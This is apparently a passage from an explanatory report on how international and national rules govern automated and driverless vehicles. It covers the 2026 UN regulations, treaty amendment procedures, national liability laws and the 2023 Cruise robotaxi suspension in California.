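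The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which limited its use mostly to traffic jams. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), FEMA, a European motorcyclists' federation, called for motorcycle safety to have the highest priority in such manoeuvres.

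The higher speed makes the handover to the driver more demanding. When the system asks the driver to take over, it normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. In ten seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The system must be able to drive safely over that distance, because the driver may have been watching a film and may not yet be ready to take over.

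### The 2026 rules for vehicles without a driver

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two regulations for vehicles that handle all of the driving, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement. Both have the same technical requirements.

Neither text binds a carmaker yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. If no more than a fifth object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had estimated that the rules would take effect in about a month. The global regulation has been on the official register since June, but each government has to write it into its own law.

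The rules have few pass marks. A manufacturer has to satisfy the authorities on five main points:

1. It runs an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road.
2. It defines the conditions in which the system may drive, such as the area, type of road, weather and light.
3. It tests the system by simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
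4. It presents a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
5. It monitors vehicles in use, reports dangerous events and fits a recorder for safety data.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. The draft set no numerical performance thresholds.

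The overall standard is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the forum's draft guidance leaves the choice of method largely to manufacturers, so two companies could apply the same standard to similar vehicles in different ways.

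A simple statistical test before launch would be impractical, however. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb for testing mines, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles were no worse than that, and more to show that they matched a careful driver, who does better than average. No company can drive that far before it sells anything. A large fleet can do so afterwards, which is a good reason to require monitoring. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. At 50,000 miles a year each, they would cover 250 million miles in under eight months. But those miles are good evidence of safety only if the software stays roughly the same.

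The forum's 2024 guidance on AI covers updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the forum's principle that updates must not significantly modify certified functions without a new certification. As with weapons reviews and European medical devices, the hard part is deciding which changes are significant.

The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly so that they could apply to vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. Many rules outside the road traffic convention had also assumed a human driver.

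### Why these amendments succeeded

The 1968 convention's voting rules helped Article 34 bis take effect. An amendment takes effect unless a third of the members object within 12 months, and a government that does nothing counts as accepting it. The amendment then binds every member that did not object. The convention had more than 80 members, so at least 27 would have had to object to stop Article 34 bis.

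| Rules | What stops a change |
|---|---|
| 1968 road traffic convention | Objections from a third of the members within 12 months |
| 1958 vehicle agreement | Objections from more than a fifth of the members within six months |
| 1998 vehicle agreement | One vote against |
| 1949 road traffic convention | Lack of express support from two-thirds of the members |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | One objection |

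The 1949 convention also requires a driver who can control the vehicle. Governments proposed a change to it like the 2016 amendment, but too few members replied in favour, and it never took effect. How each treaty treats members that do not reply seems to explain much of the difference in outcome.

Voting rules can't be the whole explanation, since the global regulation of 2026 needed consensus and got it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists 12 voters in favour, including China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, with three abstentions. Russia and the United States resisted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons later that year. The difference is probably in what a government gives up by voting yes. A weapons protocol would take an option away from an army while its rivals might keep it. Article 34 bis gave governments a new option, and a government that distrusted driverless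 cars could keep them off its roads. The global regulation lets each state decide how much of it to adopt.

Governments also shared a commercial interest in common rules, because a carmaker that meets one set can sell in many countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) cited economies of scale and international trade among its reasons for supporting the new rules. Carmakers helped write them, which made agreement easier but may also help explain why the rules contain so few pass marks.

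The forum meets three times a year, and specialist groups meet in between. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group that drafted the 2026 rules held 35 meetings in about two years. Its mandate runs for three more years, with at least two rounds of amendments planned. The members of the mine ban and the laser protocol have no technical body that could revise a definition in this way. Even for road vehicles, the road traffic convention did not allow a vehicle without a driver until 2022, nine years after the carmakers' first proposal.

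### What the amendment left to national law

Article 34 bis doesn't settle who pays the fine if the minibus runs a red light. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving lets driverless vehicles operate in approved areas if a human supervisor can deactivate them remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and protects the person in the car from prosecution for the system's driving. Much of that act is not yet in force.

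Vehicle approval and permission to operate are also separate. Once Regulation 185 takes effect, Belgium might have to accept Germany's approval of the minibus's driving system but could still refuse to let the minibus carry passengers without a driver.

The United States never joined the 1968 convention, but it belongs to the 1949 one, whose driver clause is unchanged. On the strict reading, a driverless taxi in San Francisco is hard to reconcile with that clause. No government is known to have brought a claim over such taxis.

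American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must be objective and specific, so a rule based on safety cases fits the US system badly. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a government that can't adopt a global regulation is expected to give the forum its reasons in writing.

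China belongs to neither road traffic convention, so it could allow robotaxis without a treaty amendment. It helped lead the drafting of the global regulation and is adding stricter rules at home. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes planned mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements and rules on training users. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the Chinese standard was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026.

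### The Cruise suspension

The best-documented enforcement case took place under California law. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it.

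On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles. It found that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information, either of which is grounds for suspension under state regulations. The department said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording, and a law firm hired by the company later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it all.

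Federal action followed under a different law, the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that had made the car pull over. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report.

The fines were small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage because it ended the driverless service, which Cruise never restarted. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. California could act just 22 days after the crash because Cruise needed its permission to operate. NHTSA doesn't license vehicles before sale, so it generally has to find a defect or a breach of its rules once the vehicles are on the road.

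The 2026 rules require a recorder that could help in a similar dispute. It must store safety data in a standard format that others can read, so investigators could probably confirm that a car had moved again after a crash without relying on a video call with its maker.
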